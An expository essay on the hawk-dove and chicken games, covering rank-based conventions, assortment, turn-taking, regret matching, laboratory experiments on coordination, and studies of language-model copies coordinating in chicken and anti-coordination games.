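Roles settle a contest only if the player who should yield would do worse by fighting. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent a rank. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets f and the other gets nothing. The remaining payoffs are the same for everyone, with T = 1, R = 0.6 and S = 0.4 in the main example.

An agent that outranks everybody gets S by yielding to a hawk and f, on average, by fighting it. Once f reaches S, hawk is at least as good as dove against any opponent, and the agent stops following the convention. In the example game, this would happen when the strongest player's expected payoff from a fight reached 3. A coin toss fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason, since defecting is better whatever the other player does.

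Agents lower in the ranking keep to the convention for longer. With random partners, an agent that is stronger than 60% of the others gets f in 60% of its fights, so it expects 0.6f from fighting a hawk. It gains by refusing to yield only if this expected payoff exceeds S. When f = 0.7, an agent has to be stronger than at least 57% of the others to gain, which is true of nine agents in a population of 20.

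Those nine play hawk as both hosts and visitors, which affects everyone else. The weakest agents lose every fight, so with these payoffs they should yield even as visitors once more than half of hosts play hawk. In the simulations, the convention collapsed when f was near 0.7. The top half of the population then always played hawk and the bottom half always played dove.

The convention survived at every value of f when agents could choose whom to visit. They don't know each other's ranks, but they learn that visiting some hosts brings low payoffs. The strongest agent still plays hawk at home, but nobody comes, so its aggression there causes few fights. When it visits others, they yield. Everyone else can find a host that plays dove, so even the weakest agent can play hawk when visiting. Agents protect themselves in this way without forming a coalition or communicating.

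Greater inequality of strength didn't always produce more bullies, the agents that always played hawk. Their share peaked at about 20% when f was 0.7 and fell to about 15% at 0.9. Weak agents also earned more than strong ones, because they had more visitors and collected S from each. This result depends on S being positive, so that a host gains each time it yields, and on hosts being able to receive any number of visitors.

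Once f has reached S, agents who choose their partners always settle on the paradoxical rule. The bourgeois rule would require every weaker agent to yield when visiting, but even the second-weakest can visit the weakest and win a fight. Foley and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether the paradoxical rule is a convention. Lewis's definition requires an alternative that would also have worked, and the obvious one, the bourgeois rule, is no longer stable.

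In another version, an agent's rank depends on its wealth, meaning its accumulated payoffs, which the program checks every 1,000 rounds. A host that yields attracts many visitors, grows rich and rises in rank. It then learns that it can win fights at home and starts playing hawk there. Visitors stop coming, so it earns less, loses its rank and learns to yield again. Every agent goes through this cycle, so differences in wealth even out over time. About 11% of meetings are fights, compared with 31% when partners are random and ranks are fixed. Fights still occur because visitors have to find out which hosts have become aggressive. If agents are slow to change whom they visit, a cycle can last longer than the whole simulation, and high-ranked agents stay rich.

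### Like meeting like

In evolutionary theory, "correlation" also means the tendency of individuals to meet others of their own type, which biologists call *assortment*. It can arise, for example, because relatives live near each other. Skyrms discusses both meanings in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, with a section on "correlation mechanisms" in his chapter on mutual aid and another chapter on correlated convention.

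Both kinds of correlation can reduce fighting, but in opposite ways. A shared cue makes hawks meet doves, while assortment makes hawks meet other hawks more often than they would by chance, so hawks do worse and become rarer. Suppose each animal in the example game always plays hawk or always plays dove. It is guaranteed an opponent of its own type in 10% of its meetings and meets a random member of the population in the rest. Hawks then fall from 40% of the population to 24%. When the 10% rises to 2/9, or about 22%, they disappear.

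| | A hawk's chance of meeting a hawk | A dove's chance of meeting a hawk | Meetings between two hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing | 40% | 40% | 16% | 5.4 |
| Shared cue | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| 10% assortment | 32% | 22% | 8% | 6.1 |
| 22% assortment | no hawks | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Strong assortment gives a higher average payoff than any correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike, the best of which uses a private device and gives only 6 3/7. But assortment gives no reason to yield to a player who could choose freely. With 10% assortment, a dove would average 7.0 instead of 6.1 if it played hawk against the same opponents. Doves survive because an animal born as a hawk meets more hawks than a dove does.

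In the hub networks simulated by Foley and colleagues, each agent also has a fixed action, but hawks seek out doves. Agents with different actions therefore meet, which is the reverse of assortment. No agent gains by changing its action against its usual partner.

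## Repeated play without an outside signal

Two drivers who meet at the same narrow bridge every morning remember what happened the day before. If one went first yesterday, the other can go first today. Their shared history replaces the coin, as long as they interpret it the same way.

### Taking turns

Suppose that exactly one player played hawk in the last round of the example game, and the two swap actions every round from then on. They never both play hawk, and each player's payoff alternates between 9 and 3, averaging 6. Over many rounds, each player is the only hawk half the time, as when a fair coin toss picks the hawk, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every round.

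If the players stick to the schedule whatever happens, neither can gain by breaking it. A player who breaks it changes only the current round, and in that round hawk is the better reply to dove and dove the better reply to hawk. Yielding may also be easier to accept than after a coin toss, because the player who gets 3 today knows they will get 9 tomorrow.

A round with two hawks or two doves leaves the players in identical positions, so they can't use the result to decide who takes the first turn. If they mix independently, exactly one of them plays hawk in 48% of rounds, so they need about two rounds on average to reach this outcome.

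Players who meet repeatedly can do even better by both playing dove every time, which gives them 7 each. This isn't a correlated equilibrium of the single game, because each would gain 2 by playing hawk. But they can deter each other by threatening to answer hawk with hawk in every later round, which would force the player who broke the agreement to yield. That player would gain 2 today and lose 4 in each later round, which isn't worth it if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. Economists call this collusion. It depends on the threat of punishment, unlike turn-taking, where players use past rounds only to tell whose turn it is.

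### Regret matching

Turn-taking requires a common rule. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) asked whether players' actions could become correlated without one if each player adjusted to their own past results, and proposed a procedure called *regret matching*.

Suppose a player has just played hawk. They work out how much more they would have earned in total by playing dove in every round in which they played hawk, if the other player's actions had not changed. Their regret is this amount divided by the number of all rounds so far, or zero if the amount is negative. They switch to dove with a probability equal to their regret divided by a fixed number μ, and otherwise play hawk again. A player who has just played dove does the same with the actions reversed.

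The number μ has to be large enough that a player always has some chance of repeating their last action. In the example game, any μ above 3 will do. Playing dove instead of hawk would have gained 3 against a hawk and lost 2 against a dove, and playing hawk instead of dove would have had the opposite effects. Here is one possible run with μ = 4, in which both players happen to start with hawk:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Regrets after the round | Chances of switching next |
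|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hawk | Hawk | 3 and 3 | 75% and 75% |
| 2 | Dove | Dove | 1 and 1 | 25% and 25% |
| 3 | Hawk | Dove | 1/3 and 0 | 8% and 0 |
| 4 | Hawk | Dove | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both players play hawk in round 1 and crash, so each regrets not yielding, and both switch to dove. After round 2, each regrets not playing hawk in that round. Each player's total regret for playing dove is 2, or 1 per round, but only player 1 happens to switch. In round 3, player 1 gains 2 by playing hawk, which doesn't fully offset the 3 lost by playing hawk in round 1. Player 1's total regret for hawk is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, or 1/3 per round. Another round of the same play removes this regret. From then on neither player switches, so player 1 gets 9 every round and player 2 gets 3.

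Player 2 has no regrets, even though independent mixing would give 5.4, because regret matching takes the other player's actions as given. Against an opponent who always plays hawk, 3 is the best player 2 could have done. The calculation leaves out the possibility that player 1 would have backed down if player 2 had held out.

The chance of repeating an action is essential. If players always switched when they had any regret, two players who started as hawks would both switch to dove, then both switch back to hawk, and so on forever. They would average a payoff of 3.5 and never have exactly one hawk. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the same problem in a game where players want to choose the same action.

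### The long-run result

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, then with probability one the long-run frequencies of the pairs of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. These frequencies are the share of rounds in which both players played hawk, the share in which only player 1 did, and so on. For any distance, however small, they eventually stay within that distance of the set, but they needn't settle on any one equilibrium.

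The connection with correlated equilibrium is easy to see in the example game. Player 1's regret for hawk is 3 times the share of rounds with two hawks, minus 2 times the share in which only player 1 played hawk. It is zero when

2 × (share with only player 1 playing hawk) ≥ 3 × (share with two hawks),

which is the obedience condition for "hawk" with frequencies in place of probabilities. The same is true for dove. So when all regrets have disappeared, the players have behaved as if a mediator had been advising them and they had no reason to disobey.

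The harder part is to show that regrets disappear. Hart and Mas-Colell first prove this for a slightly different procedure. Suppose a player's regret is a for hawk and b for dove. The player chooses hawk with probability b/(a + b) and dove with probability a/(a + b), whatever they played last. Let g be dove's payoff minus hawk's in the next round. Choosing hawk adds g to the total regret for hawk, and choosing dove subtracts g from the total for dove. Weighting the two expected changes by the current regrets and adding them gives abg/(a + b) − abg/(a + b) = 0. So a new round doesn't add to the existing regrets on average, and dividing by a larger number of rounds makes them smaller. Expected regret shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

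This second procedure removes a player's regret whatever the opponent does. Regret matching is simpler, but an opponent who knew a player was using it could keep that player's regret above zero.

To use regret matching, a player needs to know the other's past actions but not their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a version for players who know only which actions they can take and what payoffs they have received, and not even how many others are in the game.

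In every version, each player chooses separately in each round. Hart and Mas-Colell attribute the correlation to the history that all players observe, which they call a "natural coordination device".

### Which equilibrium?

In a game of conflict, this result rules out as little as Aumann's theorem about rational players does. The players could end up near an equilibrium with one permanent hawk, the mixed equilibrium, or even a correlated equilibrium that is worse than the mixed one.

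Hart and Mas-Colell point out that under regret matching, the frequencies either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or keep leaving the set of correlated equilibria, however close they stay to it. If they came close to equal thirds in the example game, neither player would have any regret, because both obedience conditions hold strictly there. Each player would then repeat their last action every round, and the frequencies would move away from equal thirds. For the same reason, they can't settle at the frequencies of a fair coin toss. Regret matching therefore never leads to lasting turn-taking in this game, and the run in the table shows how easily one player can end up playing hawk permanently.

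In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), Foster and Vohra had already considered another learning rule, in which players forecast each other's actions and choose the best reply to the forecast. The forecasts are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that the opponent plays hawk in about 40% of the rounds for which the forecast of hawk was 40%. Their play also approaches the set of correlated equilibria. For every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated rule leads to it, so we would need to know exactly how two players learn to predict where their play will end up.

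### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In regret matching, a player considers each action separately. A simpler test, dating back to Hannan's work in 1957, is whether a player would have earned more by choosing the same action in every round. If no player would have earned more this way, the frequencies of play form a *coarse correlated equilibrium*.

Moulin and Vial introduced coarse correlated equilibrium in 1978 using a different setup. Each player decides, before hearing any recommendation, whether to let the device choose for them or to pick an action themselves. A distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by opting out when everyone else accepts the device. This is easier to satisfy than the ordinary obedience conditions, because a player who accepts can't change their mind after hearing the recommendation.

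Forges and Ray give an example with three actions per player in which the difference matters. The only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. A device that picks one of three outcomes with equal probability gives each of them 4 on average, and a player who opts out can expect at most 2⅔. But in one of the three outcomes player 1 gets only 2, and could get 4 by disobeying the recommendation after hearing it, so the device works only if players commit in advance to following it.

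When every player has two actions, coarse correlated equilibria are the same as correlated equilibria, so letting players commit in advance to follow a coin toss creates no new equilibria in chicken. Hannan's test requires only that a player do at least as well in the long run as any one fixed action would have done against the opponent's actual play. In hawk-dove, snowdrift and chicken, players who pass this test therefore reach correlated equilibria in the ordinary sense.

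### Pairs who share a past

The battle of the sexes experiment by Duffy, Lai and Lim shows how much a shared past can help. Some subjects played all 60 rounds with the same partner, and others met changing partners. Arifovic and colleagues report how often each kind of pair coordinated:

| What the computer announced | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| An action | 86% | 91% |
| A symbol with no obvious meaning | 92% | 58% |
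| Nothing | 87% | 55% |

Without announcements, people with a fixed partner did almost as well as strangers who were told what to do. Announcements made no clear difference to fixed partners, since they could already use their history together.

Arifovic and colleagues made turn-taking possible in their simulations by giving each strategy one action for odd rounds and one for even rounds. In simulated pairs without announcements, about half of the players were alternating by the last 15 rounds. The other half chose the same action every time, which gave one partner a payoff of 9 and the other 3. The simulated players coordinated equally well either way, and nothing in the learning process favoured the fairer arrangement.

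Battle of the sexes offers no reward for mutual yielding, so the pairs who played it had no opportunity to collude. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) studied pairs who played chicken many times with no signal and no communication. The payoffs were 600, 500, 200 and 100. Each player averages 350 if both mix independently, and 400 if a coin toss decides who plays hawk and who plays dove. Giving equal probability to every outcome except two hawks raises the average to 433⅓, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both players. Two doves get 500 each.

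The researchers tested whether learning from regret would bring players to equal thirds. In the treatments designed to encourage such learning, subjects didn't know the other player's payoffs but could see what they would have earned by choosing differently. Average play in these treatments was close to an equilibrium in which one player always plays hawk. In treatments less suited to regret-based learning, many pairs colluded by both playing dove. In some of these, subjects could see each other's past actions and payoffs, which makes it easier to recognise cooperation and punish a breach.

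The result for chicken can be explained without correlated equilibrium, because an outcome in which one player is always the hawk is also a Nash equilibrium. Friedman and colleagues therefore used a second game, with three actions per player. In three of the nine pairs of actions, both players get nothing. In the other six, one gets 200 and the other 100. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and average 100 each. Playing only the six paying pairs, equally often, is a correlated equilibrium in which they average 150 each.

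Average play came close to this better equilibrium. This may be because players who take turns switching to their best reply pass through all six good pairs in a fixed order and never land on a bad one. In chicken, the same process stops once it reaches a pair with one hawk. People can evidently correlate their actions using only the history of play, but whether they share the gains depends on the game.

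### One population or two

Even when two players are strangers, their groups may share a past. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this in eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The students could switch between hawk and dove at any time, and earned money continuously according to what the others were doing at that moment.

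The payoffs were 15, 9, 3 and 0, so in the mixed equilibrium players choose hawk two thirds of the time and earn 5 each on average. In half of the periods, each subject played against everyone else in the session. In the other half, the computer divided the subjects into two fixed groups, and each subject played only against members of the other group. Nobody told them which arrangement was in use, and the screen looked the same in both.

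In theory, two separate groups that play each other are in the same position as owners and intruders, so mixing is unstable and a small difference between the groups should grow. If everyone plays everyone, all players face about the same share of hawks, and that share should return to two thirds.

| | Everyone plays everyone | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in hawk play between the groups, at the end | 23 points | 60 points |
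| Earnings as a share of the maximum, at the end | 55% | 77% |

In the single population, hawk play reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. The gap of 23 points is about what chance would produce in groups this small. With two groups, one became hawkish and the other dovish, but on average one member of the hawkish group still played dove and one or two members of the dovish group still played hawk. Hawks had more reason to conform because, in the pure equilibrium, a hawk who switches loses 6, while a dove who switches loses 3.

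Subjects didn't need to know that the groups existed. Group membership was a role nobody could see, but subjects learned to act on it because it determined whom they met.

The computer gave everyone a random starting action in each period, so the researchers could check whether earlier periods affected play. When the random start clearly favoured the group that had been hawkish in the previous period, that group ended up hawkish again about 90% of the time. When it clearly favoured the other group, the two groups were about equally likely to become the hawks. The old hawks may have become hawks again in about half of these cases because players remembered the previous period, or because one group contained more aggressive people.

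It may take a long time for one group to settle on hawk and the other on dove. Oprea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Friedman in which subjects played only 10 to 16 separate rounds. With two groups, play came within one player of a pure equilibrium in 14% of cases and stayed within two players of the mixed one in 81%. The strangers in Duffy, Lai and Lim's experiment also belonged to two groups, of three members each, and still coordinated only 60% of the time after 50 rounds without announcements.

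### Learning from a few encounters

Even with unlimited time, two groups may never separate. The prediction that they will separate depends on the assumption that the action with the higher current payoff becomes more common. Subjects in Oprea and colleagues' experiment could easily identify that action because they could see the average of their opponents' choices at every moment. Buyers and sellers of houses usually know about only a few deals, so they may find it harder to identify.

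*Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) models two large populations in which newcomers gradually replace existing members. In one version of the model, a newcomer tries each action a few times, each time against a different member of the other population, and then permanently adopts the action with the higher average payoff.

Suppose newcomers in the example game try each action twice. Population 1 is 99% hawks and population 2 is 99% doves, which is very close to a pure equilibrium. A newcomer to population 2 has about a 2% chance of meeting one of population 1's rare doves while trying hawk. If that happens, hawk averages 4.5 and dove averages 3, so the newcomer becomes a hawk. A newcomer to population 1 has the same chance of meeting one of population 2's rare hawks while trying hawk. In that case hawk averages 4.5 and dove averages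 7, so the newcomer becomes a dove. In both populations, about 2% of newcomers adopt an action that only 1% of members were using. The rare action becomes more common, and the populations move away from the pure equilibrium.

To find where they end up, let p be the share of hawks in the other population. A newcomer becomes a hawk if both trials of hawk meet doves, or if one does and both trials of dove meet hawks. The probability of this is

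(1 − p)² + 2p³(1 − p).

It equals p when p is about 42%. Both populations settle at this share if each starts with some hawks and some doves. Collisions then make up about 18% of meetings, even though the two populations have different roles and could avoid every collision. Players average about 5.3, slightly worse than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Larger samples prevent this. With four trials of each action, a newcomer to population 2 who meets one dove while trying hawk averages 2.25, less than the 3 from yielding. One rare encounter no longer changes a player's choice, and the pure equilibria become stable.

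Newcomers also do better if they know the payoffs and only have to estimate how often opponents play hawk. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if all newcomers observe the same number of opponents (at least two), the populations almost always separate into hawks and doves. When some newcomers observe few opponents and others observe many, mixing can again be stable. They also ran 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes for each kind of learning. When newcomers knew the payoffs, the populations separated in 90% of cases and mixed equally in 10%. When newcomers had to try both actions, the populations separated in about 50% of cases and mixed equally in about 40%.

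These percentages depend on which combinations the researchers chose, so they don't measure how common stable mixing is in practice. As a direct test, Arigapudi and colleagues suggest repeating the two-group experiment but showing each subject only what their own opponent did. They predict that, for some payoffs, the groups would then keep colliding.

### When history can serve as a cue

Players can use a shared history to coordinate only once their experiences in it have differed. For a fixed pair, a single round in which exactly one played hawk is enough, if both remember it and draw compatible conclusions. They may then take turns playing hawk, or the first hawk may keep that role forever. Members of two groups don't need to remember one another, but they have to keep meeting the other group and learn fairly accurately how its members behave.

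In a single population of strangers, neither condition holds. A driver who yielded yesterday may think it is their turn to go first, but today's opponent didn't see that meeting and may have yielded yesterday too. Unless the two differ in some visible way, such as role or reputation, they can't use their separate histories to decide who should yield.

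## Copies of a language model playing chicken

Two copies of a language model that receive the same text tend to work through it in the same way and reach the same answer. This helps when they need to choose the same action. In chicken, it can lead both copies to yield, but makes it harder for one to play hawk while the other plays dove.

### What identical reasoning can achieve

Suppose each copy is certain that the other will choose exactly as it does. In the example game, playing hawk then leads to a crash and a payoff of 0, while yielding gives each copy 7, so both should yield. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that exact copies that reason this way use whichever strategy gives the highest payoff when both use it. If both play hawk with probability q in the example game, each gets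 an average payoff of 7 − 2q − 5q², which is highest when q is zero.

If both copies play dove, each gets 7, which is more than the 6 3/7 from the best private device. But both playing dove isn't a correlated equilibrium, so the copies do it only if they accept evidential decision theory, in which what a choice reveals about the other player matters. In causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

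Even copies that accept this reasoning may still need a signal. In Roth's road crossing, two copies using the same probability do best when each goes with probability 1/202, which gives each an average payoff of about 0.0025. A traffic light gives each 0.5. Copies can do as well without a signal only when the combined payoff to two doves is at least as high as the combined payoff to a hawk and a dove.

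Copies can sometimes choose different actions if they randomize. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two agents who choose independently among K options with the same probabilities choose differently at most 1 − 1/K of the time. Chicken has two options, so exactly one copy plays hawk in at most half of meetings.

### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues had five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B) play chicken with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10. The prompt included a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, and a statement that the other agent saw this information too.

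When the prompt didn't mention similarity, most models yielded about 90% of the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Given almost any similarity percentage, most yielded every time, but Claude yielded 70% to 90% of the time when that percentage was below 80%.

At 0% similarity, Gemini yielded only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. The rationale was that a completely different player wouldn't choose the same action, so driving straight was safe. But if both players saw 0% and followed this reasoning, they would crash. The percentage is a public signal, but both players get the same hint from it, and it doesn't indicate which of them should yield.

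Models may also yield by default. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that 20 of 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, though the index combined two versions of chicken with other games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models played one-round matches of chicken. Granite4.1 8B played hawk in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. At those rates, two copies of the 8B model would crash in about 92% of meetings, and two copies of the 3B model would always yield. An 8B model facing a 3B model would almost always produce one hawk and one dove.

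### Thirteen models against their own copies

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a language model that could not communicate would do better than independent mixing. Thirteen models played one-shot games against copies of themselves, and the researchers told each copy that its counterpart was the same model. Each copy saw the payoffs and gave a probability for each action. The two-player games had two to ten actions and included chicken and anti-coordination, in which both players gain by choosing differently.

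Two of the models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which the companies run on their own servers. Both companies have since released newer generations, Gemini 4 and GPT-6. The other eleven were small open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters: six Gemma models, two Llama models, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-Mini and DeepSeek-R1 14B. The Gemma models came from generations 2, 3 and 4, so some were already old.

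The score compares the players' total payoff, a, with three other totals: N, from the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total; O, from the best pair of actions; and W, from the worst pair.

- If a is at least N, the score is (a − N)/(O − N).
- If a is below N, the score is (a − N)/(N − W).

A score of 0 therefore matches the equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result and −1 the worst. The researchers averaged the scores over all trials.

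In chicken, both hosted models scored well above zero. Most open-weight models scored near zero, with a low of −0.21, although Gemma 3 12B reached 0.76 and DeepSeek-R1 14B reached 0.53. Anti-coordination was harder for the open-weight models, and several scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B.

Gemma's two results may both come from its copies choosing the same action. This leads to bad results in anti-coordination, but in chicken the copies can do very well if both play dove.

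### What a high score means

Here is how different ways of playing the example game would score:

| Way of playing | Average total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 14 | 1 |
| Best private device | 12.86 | 0.64 |
| Equal thirds | 12.67 | 0.58 |
| Coin toss | 12 | 0.38 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium, each copy reports a 40% chance of hawk | 10.8 | 0 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium, each copy picks one action at random | 10.8 | 0.38 |
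| Both always play hawk | 0 | −1 |

No correlated equilibrium of this game scores more than 0.64. Copies that score higher yield together so often that either could gain by playing hawk, so they outscore the mixed Nash equilibrium but are not in equilibrium themselves.

In the two rows for the mixed equilibrium, copies that mix in the Nash proportions score 0 if they report their probabilities, but 0.38 if each picks one action in every trial. The average payoff is the same in both cases, but the formula uses different scales for gains and losses, so the good trials outweigh the bad ones. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that the copies did better than the equilibrium on average.

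The scores also depend on the payoffs, which Sinishaw and colleagues don't list for chicken. In standard hawk-dove and snowdrift, a pair of doves and a hawk-dove pair each score 1. If a hawk and a dove together collect more than two doves do, only the hawk-dove pair scores 1. So we can't tell from a high chicken score alone whether the copies took opposite actions or both yielded. The paper also doesn't report a comparison in which the copies didn't know they were copies, so habitual caution could produce the same result as superrationality.

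### Player 1 and Player 2

Anti-coordination gives clearer evidence, because copies can do well only by choosing differently from each other. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and battle of the sexes, and at least 0.86 in the other four of the seven kinds of game, which include chicken and anti-coordination.

Copies with nothing to tell them apart seem unlikely to score so high. In the simplest anti-coordination game, each player gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that, with k actions, a player who picks uniformly at random differs from the other with probability (k − 1)/k, whatever the other does. If each copy picks a single action this way, their average score is 1 − 2/k, the highest any shared set of probabilities can give. This averages 0.57 over games with two to ten actions. Unless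 the payoffs in the experiment were very different from these, something probably led GPT's two copies to behave differently from each other.

The player number is an obvious way for the copies to break the tie. Sinishaw and colleagues say they queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, but they attribute the poor anti-coordination scores to the lack of a player index that could break the tie. They don't print the prompt, so it is unclear whether each copy saw its number. In battle of the sexes, the players prefer different outcomes, so each copy must have had some way to tell which payoffs were its own. If the same prompt format labelled the players in every game, the copies could have used the rule "Player 1 plays hawk" in chicken. The number would then be a role, like owner or intruder, and the copies could reach a pure Nash equilibrium with one hawk and one dove. The researchers plan to release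 their code, which should show whether the copies saw their numbers.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows how much such a label can matter. Two agents running the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model had ten steps to collect eight targets. At each step they chose targets simultaneously, and if both chose the same one, neither got it. They were instructed to work out a division of labour from the scene and their roles. The table gives the share of attempts in which they collected all eight targets. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

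| How the prompt described the two agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identically | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| As A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| As Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% |

With a difference of one character, the agents succeeded in most attempts, while randomness alone helped little. But the agents also needed to know how to use their labels. Agents labelled Leader and Follower never succeeded at temperature 0 without the instructions about dividing the work. People playing battle of the sexes had similar trouble with announcements that had no obvious meaning.

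An accidental difference in what the agents see can also lead them to choose differently. With a simpler prompt, they succeeded in 40.7% of attempts when both saw the targets in the same order, and in 94.7% when one saw the list reversed. Each tended to pick the target that stood out most in its own list. In Sinishaw and colleagues' games, a copy's position in the payoff table might have had a similar effect.

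Neither of Yuan and colleagues' agents had a preference about which targets it collected. In chicken, each player would prefer to be the hawk, so a label might not settle the roles as easily.

### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium assumes that players always follow a recommendation when doing so is in their interest, but people given recommendations in chicken often don't. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) allows for these mistakes. It extends *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players act independently and choose better actions more often than worse ones, by letting their actions be correlated.

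The new definition relaxes each obedience condition by an amount called *slack*. In the example game, player 1's conditions become

- told hawk: 3p(HH) − 2p(HD) ≤ slack for hawk;
- told dove: 2p(DD) − 3p(DH) ≤ slack for dove.

Player 2 has two similar conditions. Many distributions usually satisfy all four conditions, so the definition selects the one with the highest *entropy*, the one that spreads probability most evenly over the four pairs of actions. Each choice of slack therefore gives a single prediction.

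With no slack, the prediction for the example game is two hawks in 19% of meetings, exactly one in 56% and two doves in 25%. More slack moves the prediction towards 25% for each of the four pairs of moves. The definition can't describe players who always follow a coin toss, since they would produce exactly one hawk every time. It also doesn't fit Duffy and Feltovich's subjects well, since without advice both players yielded in 34% of rounds.

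Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on other games. For people, they used published data on twelve games with two actions per player. The average discrepancy between prediction and behaviour was 0.0040 under the new definition, compared with 0.0093 under ordinary quantal response equilibrium. They also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each, all older than GPT-5.6 Luna. For pairs of models, the new definition reduced the discrepancy by only 3%, from 0.243 to 0.235. For pairs of a person and a model, the ordinary version did better. However, no person played a model; the researchers combined separate records of each, so the two players' choices were necessarily independent.

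We can learn little about signals from these results. In all twelve games the mixed Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium, so a mediator's signals can't produce any other equilibrium. The models received no shared signal and each decision came from a separate request, so the new definition's slightly better fit isn't evidence that they correlated their choices. The new definition also had four adjustable parameters to fit three independent frequencies, while the alternative had one. The researchers measured the fit on the same data they used to set the parameters.

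### Would models follow a signal?

No published experiment appears to have given language models a coin toss or a private recommendation in chicken. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested a visible cue in a different game with conflicting interests. Two players each say who should get each disc on a board. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Players can avoid disputes by giving each disc to whoever is nearer. Against the recorded choices of human players, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that always followed this rule.

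Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a test that gives them recommendations in chicken would need to distinguish strategic obedience from habit. Duffy and Feltovich's "very good" device, which isn't an equilibrium, could help with this. A model trying to maximise its own payoff should disobey the device when it recommends "dove", if the model expects its copy to obey.
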